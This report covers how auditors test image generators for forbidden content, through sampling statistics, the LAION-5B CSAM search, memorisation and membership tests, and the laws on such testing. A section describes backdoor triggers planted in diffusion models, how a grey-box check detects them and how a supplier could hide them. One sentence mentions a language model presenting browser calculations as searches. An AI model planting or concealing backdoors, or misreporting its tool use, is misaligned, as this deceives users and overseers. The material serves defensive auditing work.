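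Auditors often don't know the error rates precisely enough to make these corrections. *FVH-Bench* (2026), a safety benchmark for image generators, measures false positives on 200 harmless images. Even a detector that flagged none of them could have a false positive rate of 1.5%, 15 times the rate in the example. Engineers choosing a CSAM detector usually can't find out how often it misses AI-generated material, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why AI Model Cards Are an Urgent Necessity for Child Safety*.

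### Presence and absence

One bad image that an auditor can reproduce proves that the system can fail. No number of good images proves that it can't, since the next one might be bad. (Election auditors can get a guarantee from a sample because they draw it from a fixed, finite set of ballots.)

Sampling therefore can't show that a system meets a standard of "never", although a single forbidden image is enough to show that it fails. If the law presumed a company non-compliant until it proved otherwise, the company could not prove compliance with such a standard through any number of test images. It is easier to test a standard that sets a maximum rate, such as 1 forbidden image in 100,000 on requests drawn at random from last month's logs. About 300,000 clean images from such requests would support a finding that the system met that limit, provided that the detector was good enough.

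### Sampling from real use

A company can make its test prompts more realistic by using requests from its own users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues did this for ChatGPT's text conversations in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations, removed the old model's reply, had a new model write another, and used a third model to grade it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. They then compared the results with the misbehaviour rates after release.

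In OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which covered about 1.3 million conversations, the median prediction was wrong by a factor of 1.5. The largest error for GPT-5.4 was a factor of 21, for a behaviour in which the model used its browser as a calculator but presented this as a search. The predicted rate was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the real rate was 35.2. Overall, the method was no more accurate than assuming that the old rates would continue. It did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and a safety team most needs to know about those 11.

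OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviour rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a service making a million images a day would produce five failures a day. Williams and colleagues also excluded conversations with attached files. An image auditor who did the same would leave out every request to edit an uploaded photograph of a real person.

Outside auditors rarely have access to private logs, but public logs can partly replace them. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) repeated the test with about 100,000 conversations that volunteers had shared in 2023 and 2024. On average, the predictions were within a factor of about three of the real rates, but they were much worse for newer uses such as long tasks with tools. An auditor could use the public Stable Diffusion prompts similarly, though old prompts would poorly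 predict how people use a new editing feature.

### Estimating rare failures with fewer samples

Wang and colleagues calculate that measuring a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within about 10% by direct counting takes around 10 million samples. Importance sampling can reduce this number. The auditor alters the model so that it fails often, counts the failures, and corrects for the alteration. If the altered model fails 1 time in 10, and the alteration made each of those failures 10,000 times more likely, the original rate is about 1 in 100,000.

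In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) tested this on two small language models and more than 300 events, some as rare as 1 in a billion. For one family of events rarer than 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, counting the computation needed to alter the model. The estimates were still rough; with 128 samples each, about 1 in 20 was wrong by a factor of 16 or more. An estimate can also be much too low if the altered model fails in only some of the ways the original does.

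Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, estimate how often a language model fails by reversing the change that safety training made to it until failures are common, then working back to the rate in the original model. Of their 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. They needed up to about 1,000 labelled outputs for rates as low as 1 in 100,000, where direct measurement can take hundreds of thousands.

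Both methods need access to the model's internal signals or weights, as does the one in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026). Outsiders have fewer options, but the method in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* uses only a model's answers. It learns which inputs cause the most failures, samples those more often and corrects for the oversampling. It needed up to 156 times fewer runs than uniform sampling. However, the researchers tested it by varying the names and numbers in a maths problem with a known answer, and nobody can define the range of possible requests for a picture that precisely.

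Jones and colleagues forecast how bad the worst request will be in a larger set. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of 10 of the actual risk.

These studies tested language models, so an auditor would have to adapt their methods to image generators. That seems possible for a diffusion model, because its starting noise comes from a known distribution. An auditor with the weights could sample the noise that leads to failures more often, then correct the estimate for that oversampling. But this kind of importance sampling estimates how often a given prompt leads to a failure, so the auditor would still need to know which prompts people use.

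### Testing repeatedly

Auditors can also build up a large sample over time. Testing 10,000 images a day for 300 days gives 3 million images. If all are clean, the average failure rate over the period was probably below 1 in a million. This is much weaker evidence about the system on the last day. If the company changed a filter the night before, only the final 10,000 images are evidence about the current version, and they show only that its failure rate is probably below about 1 in 3,300. Repeated tests are mainly useful for catching a new fault soon after it appears, if it is common enough.

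Repeating a test becomes misleading when the company can choose which results to publish. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 images has a 5% chance of producing 3,000 clean images in a row. If the company ran that test 20 times, it would have a 64% chance of getting at least one clean result. The public register of audits that Raji and colleagues propose would make this selective reporting harder to hide.

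### Arguing from safeguards

A company can also argue that failures are rare because several safeguards would have to fail at once. In OpenAI's tests of Images 2.0 in its standard mode, the filters missed about 4% of the forbidden images. Suppose 1 real request in 10,000 leads the model to draw a forbidden image. If the filters also miss 4% of those, a forbidden image will reach users in about 1 of every 250,000 requests. An auditor can measure the two steps separately with roughly a twenty-fifth of the requests needed to measure the final rate directly.

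The assumption that the filters miss the same share of forbidden images in real use as in tests may not hold. OpenAI cautions that its test prompts don't represent normal traffic. Even within the same product, the filters missed about one forbidden image in eight in thinking mode, compared with one in 25 in standard mode.

Multiplying the error rates of individual filters is riskier still. A prompt filter and an image filter that each miss 10% of forbidden requests will together miss 1% only if their mistakes are unrelated. If the same requests get past both, they could together miss 10%. OpenAI avoided this error by measuring its filters together. A company would have a stronger argument if its model had never learned to draw the forbidden thing, but an auditor needs the training data or the weights to check that.

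## Auditing the training data and the weights

Developers of image generators rarely let outsiders search their training data. The early versions of Stable Diffusion are an exception, because their developers took the training images from LAION-5B, a public index of more than five billion captioned images. In 2023 David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory searched this index for CSAM. An auditor who cannot get the data has to look for traces of it in the finished model, which is much harder.

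### Searching LAION-5B without looking at the pictures

LAION, a non-profit organisation, compiled the index from a large crawl of the web. Each entry contains a link to a picture, a caption and some automatic ratings, including the probability that the picture is unsuitable for work. Developers have to download the pictures from the websites that host them.

Thiel couldn't check the pictures by eye, because most US institutions may not legally view CSAM. Thiel (2023), in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, instead combined several automatic methods with checks by an authorised body. He described the search to Hendrix (2023), in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data*:

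1. Thiel took the entries that LAION's own software rated most likely to be unsafe and sent their links to PhotoDNA, a Microsoft service. PhotoDNA fetched each picture and compared its perceptual hash, a fingerprint that survives small changes to the picture, with those of known abuse images.
2. He passed the matches to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), whose staff may view such images. They confirmed the matches or rejected them as mistakes.
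3. He looked for entries similar to the confirmed ones, using numerical descriptions of the pictures. This gave him hundreds of thousands of new candidates to send to PhotoDNA.
4. He ran a classifier made by Thorn, a child safety organisation, on pictures that PhotoDNA didn't recognise, since a hash list can't include abuse images that nobody has reported. C3P checked the pictures with the highest scores.
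5. He compared the fingerprints in the index with a list from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. These were cryptographic hashes, which change completely if the file changes at all, so they find only exact copies.

Thiel found 3,226 suspected instances of child sexual abuse material, and outside bodies confirmed 1,008 of them, according to 404 Media's *Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse* (2023). The confirmed images are about one in 5.8 million entries, so a random sample of a million entries would probably have contained none.

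The true number is in dispute. About 30% of the links Thiel checked were dead, and he called his count a "significant undercount". His "gut feeling" was that the total could be two to five times what he had found. LAION (2024) later compared the index with 16.2 million hashes from C3P and the Internet Watch Foundation, a British organisation, and with hashes from Thiel. It found 2,236 matching links and calls this a strict upper bound, because many of the links are probably dead. But the comparison could find only exact copies of already known images. Dead links also matter for an audit of a model, since the developer may have downloaded the images while the links still worked.

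LAION withdrew the index on 19 December 2023, the day before Stanford published the report. LAION complained that it had learned of the findings from a journalist and could have acted weeks earlier. That objection is reasonable, but Alex Champandard, the AI researcher whose tip prompted Thiel's search, told 404 Media that a user's earlier report about one disturbing entry had gone unanswered for seven months.

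Removing only the illegal links from the index would also have been risky, because anyone could have compared the two versions to get a list of abuse images. LAION therefore removed them together with tens of millions of other entries that its software rated as suspicious. It released the resulting index of 5.5 billion entries, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024. Anyone who still has the old index can use the new one to clean it.

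The audit is good evidence about the index but weaker evidence about any particular model. Thiel argued that anyone who had downloaded the whole dataset would have possessed CSAM unless they took extraordinary measures to avoid it. Stability AI, the company that funded Stable Diffusion's development, replied that it had trained its models on a filtered subset. Thiel's report also cautions that these images may not have greatly changed what the models could draw, because a model can combine what it has learned from other pictures.

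No outsider can run this search on a closed dataset. Fortune (2023) reported that OpenAI said it doesn't use LAION's data, but the public can't verify this or search the pictures the company used instead. Google's developers audited an earlier LAION dataset after training the first Imagen model on it. They found pornography and racist slurs, and Google decided not to release the model. The public knows about this internal audit only because Google disclosed it.

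Companies that publish their data therefore take a risk that secretive ones avoid. Thiel told Hendrix that he suspected other generators had the same problem to varying degrees, and that newer versions of Stable Diffusion came with less information about their training. A company could allow a check of its training set without exposing the pictures, by comparing the set with the hash lists under the supervision of an auditor, who would not have to see any images.

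### Getting a model to reproduce its training pictures

If a generator produces a near-exact copy of a photograph, that is strong evidence that the developer trained it on some copy of that photograph. Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, looked for such copies in Stable Diffusion. They measured the difference between two images as

distance = √(sum of squared differences between pixel values / number of pixel values)

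A generated image counted as a copy if its distance from a training image was at most 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. For comparison, saving a picture as a medium-quality JPEG changes it by about 0.02.

The researchers expected the model to memorise pictures that appeared many times in its training data. They picked the 350,000 most duplicated pictures and generated 500 images from the caption of each, 175 million in total. Different seeds normally give different images, so they looked for captions where at least 10 of the 500 were nearly identical. They compared these images with the training set and found 94 copies. They also checked the 1,000 most suspicious images by eye, which brought the total to 109, or about one for every 3,200 captions. Most were photographs of a recognisable person, and 35% of the originals carried an explicit copyright notice that restricted their use.

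The researchers also tried to extract the 10,000 training pictures that least resembled the others, because they thought the model might have memorised these even without duplicates. They recovered none. A photographer whose pictures each appear only once in the training data therefore has little chance of extracting one from Stable Diffusion, and failing to do so is almost no evidence that the developer left the pictures out.

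Other models can memorise more. Imagen reproduced 23 of its 1,000 most duplicated training pictures and 3 of 500 unusual ones that appeared only once. Part of the large gap between 23 in 1,000 and Stable Diffusion's one in 3,200 comes from testing only the most duplicated pictures. The results for unusual pictures are a better comparison, and Stable Diffusion still does better on those.

This method needs captions from the training data, which an outside auditor may not have. Sharma and Martiniani (2026), in *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models*, found copies of training images in Stable Diffusion 1.4 without using captions. They added noise to an image, had the model remove it, and repeated both steps on the result thousands of times. The image kept changing until it became one that the model restored after almost every round. One run settled on a room with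 a yellow chair for over 2,000 rounds, then on a room with a white couch. Both were templates that online shops use to display wall art, and other researchers had already traced them to duplicated pictures in LAION's data.

The auditor needs control over the noise and the denoising steps, but not the weights, so a company could offer this control as grey-box access. The test is good for discovering what a model has memorised. It is less useful to a particular photographer, because without a prompt the auditor can't choose which pictures the model generates.

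### Testing whether one picture was in the training set

Membership inference tries to determine whether a developer trained on a picture even if the model never reproduces it. The usual method relies on the way diffusion models learn. The auditor adds known noise to the picture and measures how well the model predicts it:

error = average of (actual noise − predicted noise)²

Training reduces this error on the training pictures, so an unusually low error suggests the picture was among them. The auditor sets a threshold and flags every picture whose error falls below it. Nasr and colleagues used a more elaborate version on small models they had trained themselves. It identified over 70% of the training pictures while wrongly flagging 1% of the others.

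*Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models* (Liang and You, 2024) showed why such results were misleading. Researchers had often tested models trained hundreds of times on the same small dataset. A large commercial model may be trained on each picture only once, so it has less chance to memorise it. Other studies used a large model but took the training pictures from one dataset and the unused pictures from another, so a program could tell them apart by recognising the dataset, without using any information about the model.

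Liang and You showed this with a classifier that never used the model. The table gives their results for Stable Diffusion 1.5, first when the pictures not used in training came from a different dataset, and then when they came from LAION's own data. In each pair of figures, the first is the percentage of training pictures that the method flagged, and the second is its false positive rate.

| Method | Unused pictures from another dataset | Unused pictures from LAION |
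|---|---|---|
| Noise prediction error (a method called PIA) | 34.2 / 1.1 | 1.2 / 0.9 |
| Classifier using the model's internal signals (GSA) | 85.9 / 9.7 | 70.2 / 27.0 |
| Classifier that never uses the model | 90.0 / 11.6 | 45.9 / 39.4 |

In the fairer test, the noise prediction method did hardly better than chance. The classifier with internal signals did reveal something about the training data, but it also wrongly labelled 27% of the pictures the developer had not used as training data. The researchers had set each threshold to give a false positive rate of 1% on a separate group of pictures, so an auditor who trusted that figure would have greatly underestimated the classifier's false positives.

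Pictures that resemble a training picture are especially likely to cause false positives. In *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, Rezaei and Liu (2022) imagine an auditor who presents a membership inference test in court. The accused company could discredit the auditor by showing that the test also flags similar pictures the company never used. This would be a problem for a photographer whose pictures of a famous building look like thousands of others.

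Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make a more general objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*. To prove that a developer used a picture, the auditor has to know how often the test would flag it if the developer hadn't used it. Measuring that would require a version of the model trained without the picture, and retraining a large model is too expensive. The auditor can test other pictures instead, but can't be sure they are comparable.

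They accept extraction as sound evidence, along with two methods that the owner has to prepare in advance: watermarking the pictures and publishing a specially made picture called a canary. For example, a photographer could make 100 versions of a picture with different random marks, publish one at random and keep the others secret. If the developer never used the published version, that version has only a 1% chance of getting the highest score of the 100. This gives the auditor a known false positive rate, but the method can't help with pictures already online.

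Auditors can also test a whole collection, because weak signals from many pictures can add up. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) describes a procedure for diffusion models. The auditor takes the suspect pictures and a comparison set that the developer could not have used, and trains a small scoring model on part of each. A statistical test with a 1% threshold then checks whether the remaining suspect pictures have a higher average score than the remaining comparison pictures. A photographer could use unpublished work as the comparison set. But if the published pictures are better or more recent, the scores may differ for that reason, which is the mistake Liang and You found in earlier studies.

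A negative result from any of these tests is weak evidence too. *Difficulty Calibration Across Time for Membership Inference in Diffusion Models* (2026) presents a newer test, with the caveat that the test can't prove that a developer excluded a picture from the training data.

### A test that needs only generated images

Most membership tests use internal signals that companies don't share. *Auditing Data Provenance in Real-world Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Zhu and Wang, 2025) introduces a black-box test called Feature Semantic Consistency-based Auditing. The auditor takes a picture and its caption, and has the model generate 64 images from the caption. The auditor uses CLIP to turn the caption and all the pictures into lists of numbers, then measures how similar the generated images are to the original and whether they fit the caption about as well as the original does. A small neural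 network combines the results into a probability that the picture was in the training set.

Zhu and Wang tested this on Stable Diffusion 1.5, using equal numbers of training pictures and unused pictures from the same source. An auditor who knew the status of half the test pictures and could train the network on them was right 67.4% of the time. An auditor who knew nothing about the training data and had to train the network on another model was right 62.6% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Both results were better than the earlier tests Zhu and Wang compared, including ones with more access.

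The results are much less impressive for an innocent developer, because the published figures imply that the test wrongly flags about 37% of unused pictures when the auditor knew half the data and 13% when the auditor knew none of it. With a stricter threshold that wrongly flags only 1% of unused pictures, the test catches 16.7% of the training pictures in the first case and 5.2% in the second.

Photographers usually have many pictures, and one confirmed picture would be enough to show that a developer had used their work. But testing more pictures also raises the chance of a false accusation. If the test has a false positive rate of 13% and its errors are independent, it has a 75% chance of flagging at least one of a photographer's 10 pictures even when the developer used none of them.

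Zhu and Wang reduced this problem by requiring more confidence before flagging a picture. They then classified 200 simulated users, 100 of whom had pictures in the training data, and got 90% right using 10 pictures per user. That figure is optimistic because all 10 pictures of each affected user were in the training data, and because the researchers chose the threshold that worked best on the users they were testing.

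The test is probably weaker on a hosted product that rewrites prompts. It could still help an auditor decide whose training records to ask for, but it isn't reliable enough to show that a developer trained on a particular picture.

### Finding what a fine-tuned model has learned

An easier question for an auditor with the weights is whether someone has taught the model to draw a particular person or character. This matters most for fine-tuned models that people share online. A popular technique called LoRA stores the changes in a small file, about 25 MB for Stable Diffusion 1.5 compared with 5 GB for the full model, which is easy to make and publish. *What Lurks Within* (Yuan, Ma and colleagues, 2025) notes that sharing platforms such as Civitai rely mainly on uploaders to label their own models.

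The obvious check is to generate images and look for the person. But the uploader may have chosen an unusual word to summon them, and the auditor would have to guess it. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by comparing the fine-tuned model with the base model it came from:

1. The auditor defines the concept, such as a certain actor, with a small set of example pictures.
2. The auditor runs both models on the same noisy inputs related to that concept, but only for the late denoising steps. Prompts mostly influence the early steps, so a missing or wrong prompt matters little here.
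3. The auditor compares the errors in the two models' noise predictions.
4. If the fine-tuned model handles the concept differently enough from the base model, the auditor concludes that it has learned the concept.

The auditor never has to generate a finished picture, which made the method 18 to 40 times faster than the existing methods the researchers compared it with. They tested it on 320 models they had fine-tuned themselves, covering 50 celebrities and 10 cartoon characters, and on 690 models from Civitai, which also included characters from films and video games. It was over 90% accurate on both groups.

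The method is accurate enough to choose models for a closer look, but not to remove them automatically. Suppose a platform hosts 10,000 models, of which 100 can draw a certain actor, and the method is right 90% of the time both for models that can draw the actor and for those that can't. It would flag 90 of the 100, along with 990 models that can't draw the actor.

The auditor also has to know which concepts to look for, and needs the base model. The base model is usually easy to get, since a LoRA file doesn't work without it. But the comparison detects what fine-tuning changed, so it may miss an actor the base model could already draw. It also can't identify the pictures the uploader used.

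### Finding planted triggers

An attacker can also tamper with a model so that it behaves normally until a prompt contains a secret trigger, and then produces whatever image the attacker chose. A company may download such a model, adapt it and put it into service without noticing. Ordinary sampling would probably miss the tampering, because random prompts are unlikely to include the trigger.

*Backdoor Sentinel* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a grey-box check for backdoors. The company keeps the weights but gives the auditor logs of the model's noise predictions at each generation step and 500 clean samples that show normal behaviour. For each prompt, the auditor measures how much the prediction changes from one step to the next. It changes smoothly for normal prompts but jumps at certain steps when a prompt contains a trigger. The auditor therefore learns which prompts are suspicious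 and at which steps the jumps occur, and the company can use that information to repair the model.

The researchers tried five kinds of attack. Their detection method improved average accuracy by 11% over earlier ones, and the repair stopped 98.5% of the triggered prompts from working.

The check covers only the prompts in the logs, so it will miss a trigger that nobody used while the company was recording. The company also supplies the logs and the clean samples, so if it planted the trigger itself, it could leave out the prompts that would reveal it.

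### Who answers for open weights

Anyone can test an open model's published weights, so evidence about the model is easy to get. It is much harder to find someone accountable for what people do with it. A company that runs a hosted service keeps logs and can switch the service off, but a person who downloads the weights can generate images at home, possibly without any company ever knowing.

Responsibility for a model can be spread across many parties, as it was with Stable Diffusion 1.5. When Thiel published his findings, Stability AI pointed out that another company, Runway, had released that version. Other people had built models on top of it, and Thiel estimated that there were thousands. He recommended that distributors stop offering those without safety measures where feasible, but at the end of 2023 he knew of no removals. By September 2024 Runway had taken Stable Diffusion 1.5 off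 Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). That made the model harder to find but didn't affect the copies people already had.

Responsibility could be divided by who controlled what. The original developer chose the training data and decided to publish the weights. Whoever fine-tuned the model can answer for what they added, and comparing it with the base model can help show what that was. The person who generates an image is responsible for that image, but is often the hardest to identify.

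The sharing platforms are easier to reach, and they decide which models to list. When 404 Media asked Hugging Face about the LAION datasets, the company replied that users are responsible for the content they upload, and that it scans uploads and acts on reports. A regulator could require more, such as a concept audit before a platform lists a model, and fine platforms that don't comply. An uploader whose model was rejected could still publish it elsewhere.

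## Testing for images that are illegal to make

A single picture can prove that an image generator can produce forbidden content. But if that content is child sexual abuse material (CSAM), the auditor may commit a crime by making the picture, and another by storing it or showing it to someone as evidence. Most auditors therefore can't lawfully demonstrate this failure, which is the most serious an image generator can have.

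This failure is not rare. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Such counts show that people are making these images, but an auditor wants to know which products would help them do it.

The law on sexual images of adults often depends on consent. In England and Wales, it is an offence to intentionally create an intimate image of another person without their consent or a reasonable belief that they consent (Bailie, 2026, *Criminal Justice (Sentencing etc) Bill*), so an auditor there can test a generator with photographs of a volunteer who has agreed to it. In South Korea, possessing, saving or watching sexually explicit deepfakes is punishable by up to three years in prison, while Australia's federal offence concerns transmitting them. An audit team that works across borders would have to check the law wherever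 it makes, stores, sends or looks at its test images.

### Indirect evidence

An auditor can check the training data for known abuse images without looking at them, as Thiel did with LAION-5B. Finding any is good evidence that the developer took too little care. Even if the data contains none, the model may be able to generate such images by combining what it learned from separate, harmless pictures.

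Thorn, the organisation whose classifier Thiel used, suggests testing whether a model can draw children and whether it can draw nude adults. Thorn reasons that a model that can do both is capable of producing sexual pictures of children (Mithani, 2025, *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*). An auditor can lawfully test for each ability separately.

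This test is better at raising suspicion than at settling anything, because a carefully protected product and a careless one could be built on the same model and have the same two abilities. It is also unclear how much it helps to remove a concept from the training data. Elissa Redmiles, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, told Mithani about preliminary results from a model trained after about 94% of the images of one concept, such as children, had been removed. Her team could still make the model combine that concept with another, for example to draw a child wearing glasses, so removing most of the images may not be enough. But the experiment used a harmless combination, and a model may not handle an illegal one the same way, especially if the developer has also trained it to refuse.

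Auditors can also test the filters. A company can disconnect the generator and send forbidden requests to its prompt filter, so that requests the filter misses produce no images. An outsider using the public website can't disconnect the generator, so any request that gets through may produce an illegal image. The filter that checks finished images is harder to test, because somebody has to run it on real abuse images. Mithani reports that in the US, the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) is the only group the federal government has authorised to handle them. When one of Thorn's detection models performs badly, its engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who are allowed to store and view the material.

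Filter tests can still give an upper limit on the failure rate. For each request for an illegal image,

chance that the image reaches the user = (chance that the request passes the prompt filter) × (chance that the model then draws the image) × (chance that the image filter then misses it)

An auditor who can't measure how often the model turns forbidden requests into illegal images can assume it always does. Suppose the prompt filter lets through 1 forbidden request in 1,000, and the image filter misses 5% of known abuse images. If the filters fail independently, the limit is 1 illegal image per 20,000 forbidden requests. If they fail on the same requests, it could be as high as 1 in 1,000. Without generating anything illegal, the auditor can defend only the 1 in 1,000 limit, and only for the kinds of request they tried.

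The Tech Coalition, an industry group that works against online child abuse, recommends lawful substitutes where direct testing is impossible. For example, an auditor might check whether a particular wording gets a blocked but legal picture past the filters. If it does, the filters have a weakness, though the company may have stricter ones for child sexual abuse material. The coalition's *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026) acknowledges that the law limits what such testing can reveal.

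A lawful test can also produce illegal images by accident, and the company must then report them to NCMEC or the relevant authority. The Tech Coalition, an industry group, has written a template for these reports so that investigators know the image came from a test and that there is no ordinary suspect or victim. The group also warns against judging companies by the number of failures they report, because 500 harmful outputs in 1,000 attempts is a far higher failure rate than 500 in 10 million. This argument is correct and applies equally to low counts, though an industry group has an interest in making it.

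### The UK's testing defence

According to the UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), UK law before 2026 either blocked companies from testing whether an AI system could produce CSAM, extreme pornography or intimate images made without consent, or exposed them to significant legal risk if they tried. The memorandum sets out a "technology testing defence" to solve this problem. The defence became part of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which received Royal Assent on 29 April 2026.

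The Act doesn't allow anyone to start testing straight away. As the government designed the defence, three things have to happen:

1. The Secretary of State makes regulations that create the defence, and Parliament approves them in draft.
2. The Secretary of State authorises particular testers, without a vote in Parliament.
3. The tester works within the authorisation and any conditions attached to it.

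An authorised tester may investigate whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or whether people could use it for that. The defence can therefore cover testing ordinary commercial generators as well as tools built for abuse. It applies to a list of offences concerning the three kinds of material. Ministers can change the list through further regulations, which Parliament also has to approve.

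The UK government's *New law to tackle AI child abuse images at source* (2025) gives AI developers and charities such as the IWF as examples of possible testers. The government's memorandum adds staff of the Home Office and other departments. Neither document mentions universities, journalists or commercial auditors, although the power as described seems broad enough to include them.

The regulations may let the government attach conditions to an authorisation, suspend or withdraw it, and charge fees to recover its costs. They may also make it a crime, punishable by a fine, for a tester to break the conditions. The government promised to bring together a group of experts in AI and child safety to help design the safeguards, which have to protect sensitive data, prevent leaks and protect testers' wellbeing. These precautions seem sensible, but they may be expensive for a small charity.

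Auditors who work with model weights have another reason to want the defence, because the Act makes it an offence to adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "CSA image generator", a model optimised to make CSAM. The maximum sentence is five years. An auditor who downloaded a suspicious fine-tuned model to compare it with its base model could break this law without generating any images. According to the UK government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026) factsheet, the testing defence lets ministers permit relevant organisations to possess such models for purposes such as testing. The communications regulator Ofcom and the intelligence agencies have separate defences. The offence isn't aimed at developers of ordinary models that other people misuse.

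The factsheet, from May 2026, describes a power to permit testing and not a permission that already exists. Royal Assent alone therefore protects nobody.

Critics object that testing remains voluntary. The defence protects companies that want to test, but a company that would rather not know what its model can draw is free not to test it. It may even have a reason to avoid testing, since a bad result would be a record that the company knew about the problem. But the government could hardly have required companies to run a test that was still a crime, so it had to permit testing first. Permission also does little for outsiders. As the government described it, the power doesn't oblige a company to open an unreleased model to an authorised charity, and a developer authorised to test its own model is carrying out an internal audit.

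The UK has also created offences for tools that make fake intimate images, often called nudification tools. The Home Office gave police guidance on them in October 2026, in *Making or supplying purported intimate image generators* (2026).

### The proposed US safe harbour

The US has no comparable federal defence. AI-generated CSAM is generally illegal there, and federal law does not protect companies or researchers who produce it while testing a model. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford who co-wrote a report on the subject in July 2025, told Mithani that testers work "with one hand tied behind their backs" while offenders do not. Uncertainty about the law also discourages testing that may well be legal. An engineer at Thorn said the organisation would do more testing itself if it knew which parts were risky.

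Arkansas and some other states have exempted adversarial testing from their own laws on possessing CSAM, but a state can't protect anyone from federal prosecution. Pfefferkorn prefers a short federal law creating a safe harbour, which would protect people from prosecution if they test within set limits. As alternatives, she discusses an executive order and a Department of Justice letter promising not to prosecute such testing, much as the department decided in 2022 not to charge good-faith security researchers under the main federal hacking law. Either would be quicker than a law, but a later administration could withdraw it, as happened to President Biden's orders on AI. She also discusses private agreements between the department and individual companies, but these would be slow to arrange for a whole industry and wouldn't protect outsiders.

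There are two main objections to a safe harbour. Some people in Congress see it as a favour to large technology companies they think deserve punishment. This objection seems weak to the extent that the testing makes products safer for children. The more serious objection is that offenders could pose as testers. Pfefferkorn suggests limiting immunity to people who work for a particular company or have a contract with it. That would protect internal and commissioned audits and make impostors easier to exclude, but it would also exclude every auditor the company hadn't chosen, such as a journalist or a critical academic.

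Senator Cornyn's *Cornyn, Kim Introduce Bill to Combat AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2025) describes a narrower proposal, the PROACTIV AI Data Act, which a Republican and a Democratic senator introduced in July 2025. It would have the standards institute NIST write voluntary practices for screening training data for known CSAM. Companies that followed them would get limited protection from liability if their automated data collection accidentally picked up illegal images. The bill would make datasets easier to audit, but it wouldn't let anyone generate illegal images to test a model. It lapses unless both houses pass it before the 119th Congress ends in early January 2027.

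Outsiders can learn little about companies' own testing. Meta, Microsoft and the model-sharing platform Civitai committed in 2024 to Thorn's safety principles, which include red teaming for AI-generated CSAM. Anthropic told Mithani that its own experts test for child exploitation material, but it had not published its methods. Few companies discuss the subject, possibly because a detailed description of their tests could be used against them in court.

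### The EU's ban

The EU has instead banned certain systems outright. Its *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amends the AI Act to prohibit systems that generate CSAM and systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit material of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban applies from 2 December 2026 and covers placing these systems on the market, putting them into service and using them.

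The first two acts concern suppliers, and a supplier breaks the law in either of two situations. In one, making the material is what the system is for. In the other, all of the following are true:

- The material is a reasonably foreseeable result of the system's design, training, abilities or features.
- People can reproduce that result without significant technical changes to the system.
- The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to reliably prevent it and to correct misuse that someone has observed or reported.

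Using a system is illegal only if the user's purpose is to make the material, so someone who edits holiday photographs with a badly protected generator commits no offence under this ban. The ban on intimate images covers an edit only if it exposes more of a person's intimate parts or changes the nature of a sexual act.

An auditor can establish parts of this with ordinary methods. For example, they could show that a result is reproducible by recording the prompt and settings, repeating the test with a consenting volunteer's photograph, and having someone else do the same. It is harder to establish whether the safeguards are adequate. A recital, the part of an EU law that explains its purpose, lists examples of safeguards such as cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abuse. It describes measures as adequate if they match the state of the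 art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of the material, including when users try to bypass them in foreseeable ways.

Sampling could not prove compliance if "reliably prevent" in the article meant "never". The recital's "sufficiently reduce" suggests that a low enough failure rate would be acceptable, but the article doesn't specify a rate, and the expected standard may vary with the system and how the company released it. The word "demonstrably" also means companies need evidence that their safeguards against CSAM work, though they may not be allowed to run the most direct test. The ban on CSAM systems has an exception where national law offers a "without right" defence, so whether companies can run that test may differ between member states.

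On the day the bans took effect, the Commission published draft guidelines on how they apply. It is accepting comments until 8 January 2027. Until it finalizes the guidelines, companies that claim to comply and auditors who check those claims are working from the regulation and a draft that may change.

Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. National authorities and the EU's AI Office share enforcement, and individuals can complain to them or go to court. For the systems it supervises, the AI Office can order a company to provide access and explanations and to keep its data. It can also inspect the company's premises, copy its records and appoint independent auditors to help. A company that refuses an inspection risks a daily penalty of up to 5% of its average daily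 turnover. These powers can partly replace illegal testing, because someone who has seen the filter settings, the internal test results and the logs of abuse reports can often judge the safeguards without generating any images.

### Nudification sites on the first day of the ban

*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026), published by the investigative publication Indicator, reported that nine of the 10 most-visited nudification websites were still reachable from Germany and Italy on the morning of 2 December. The sites had received 6.3 million visits from the EU in October. This shows that the ban had not removed them, but one morning is too early to judge how well authorities will enforce it.

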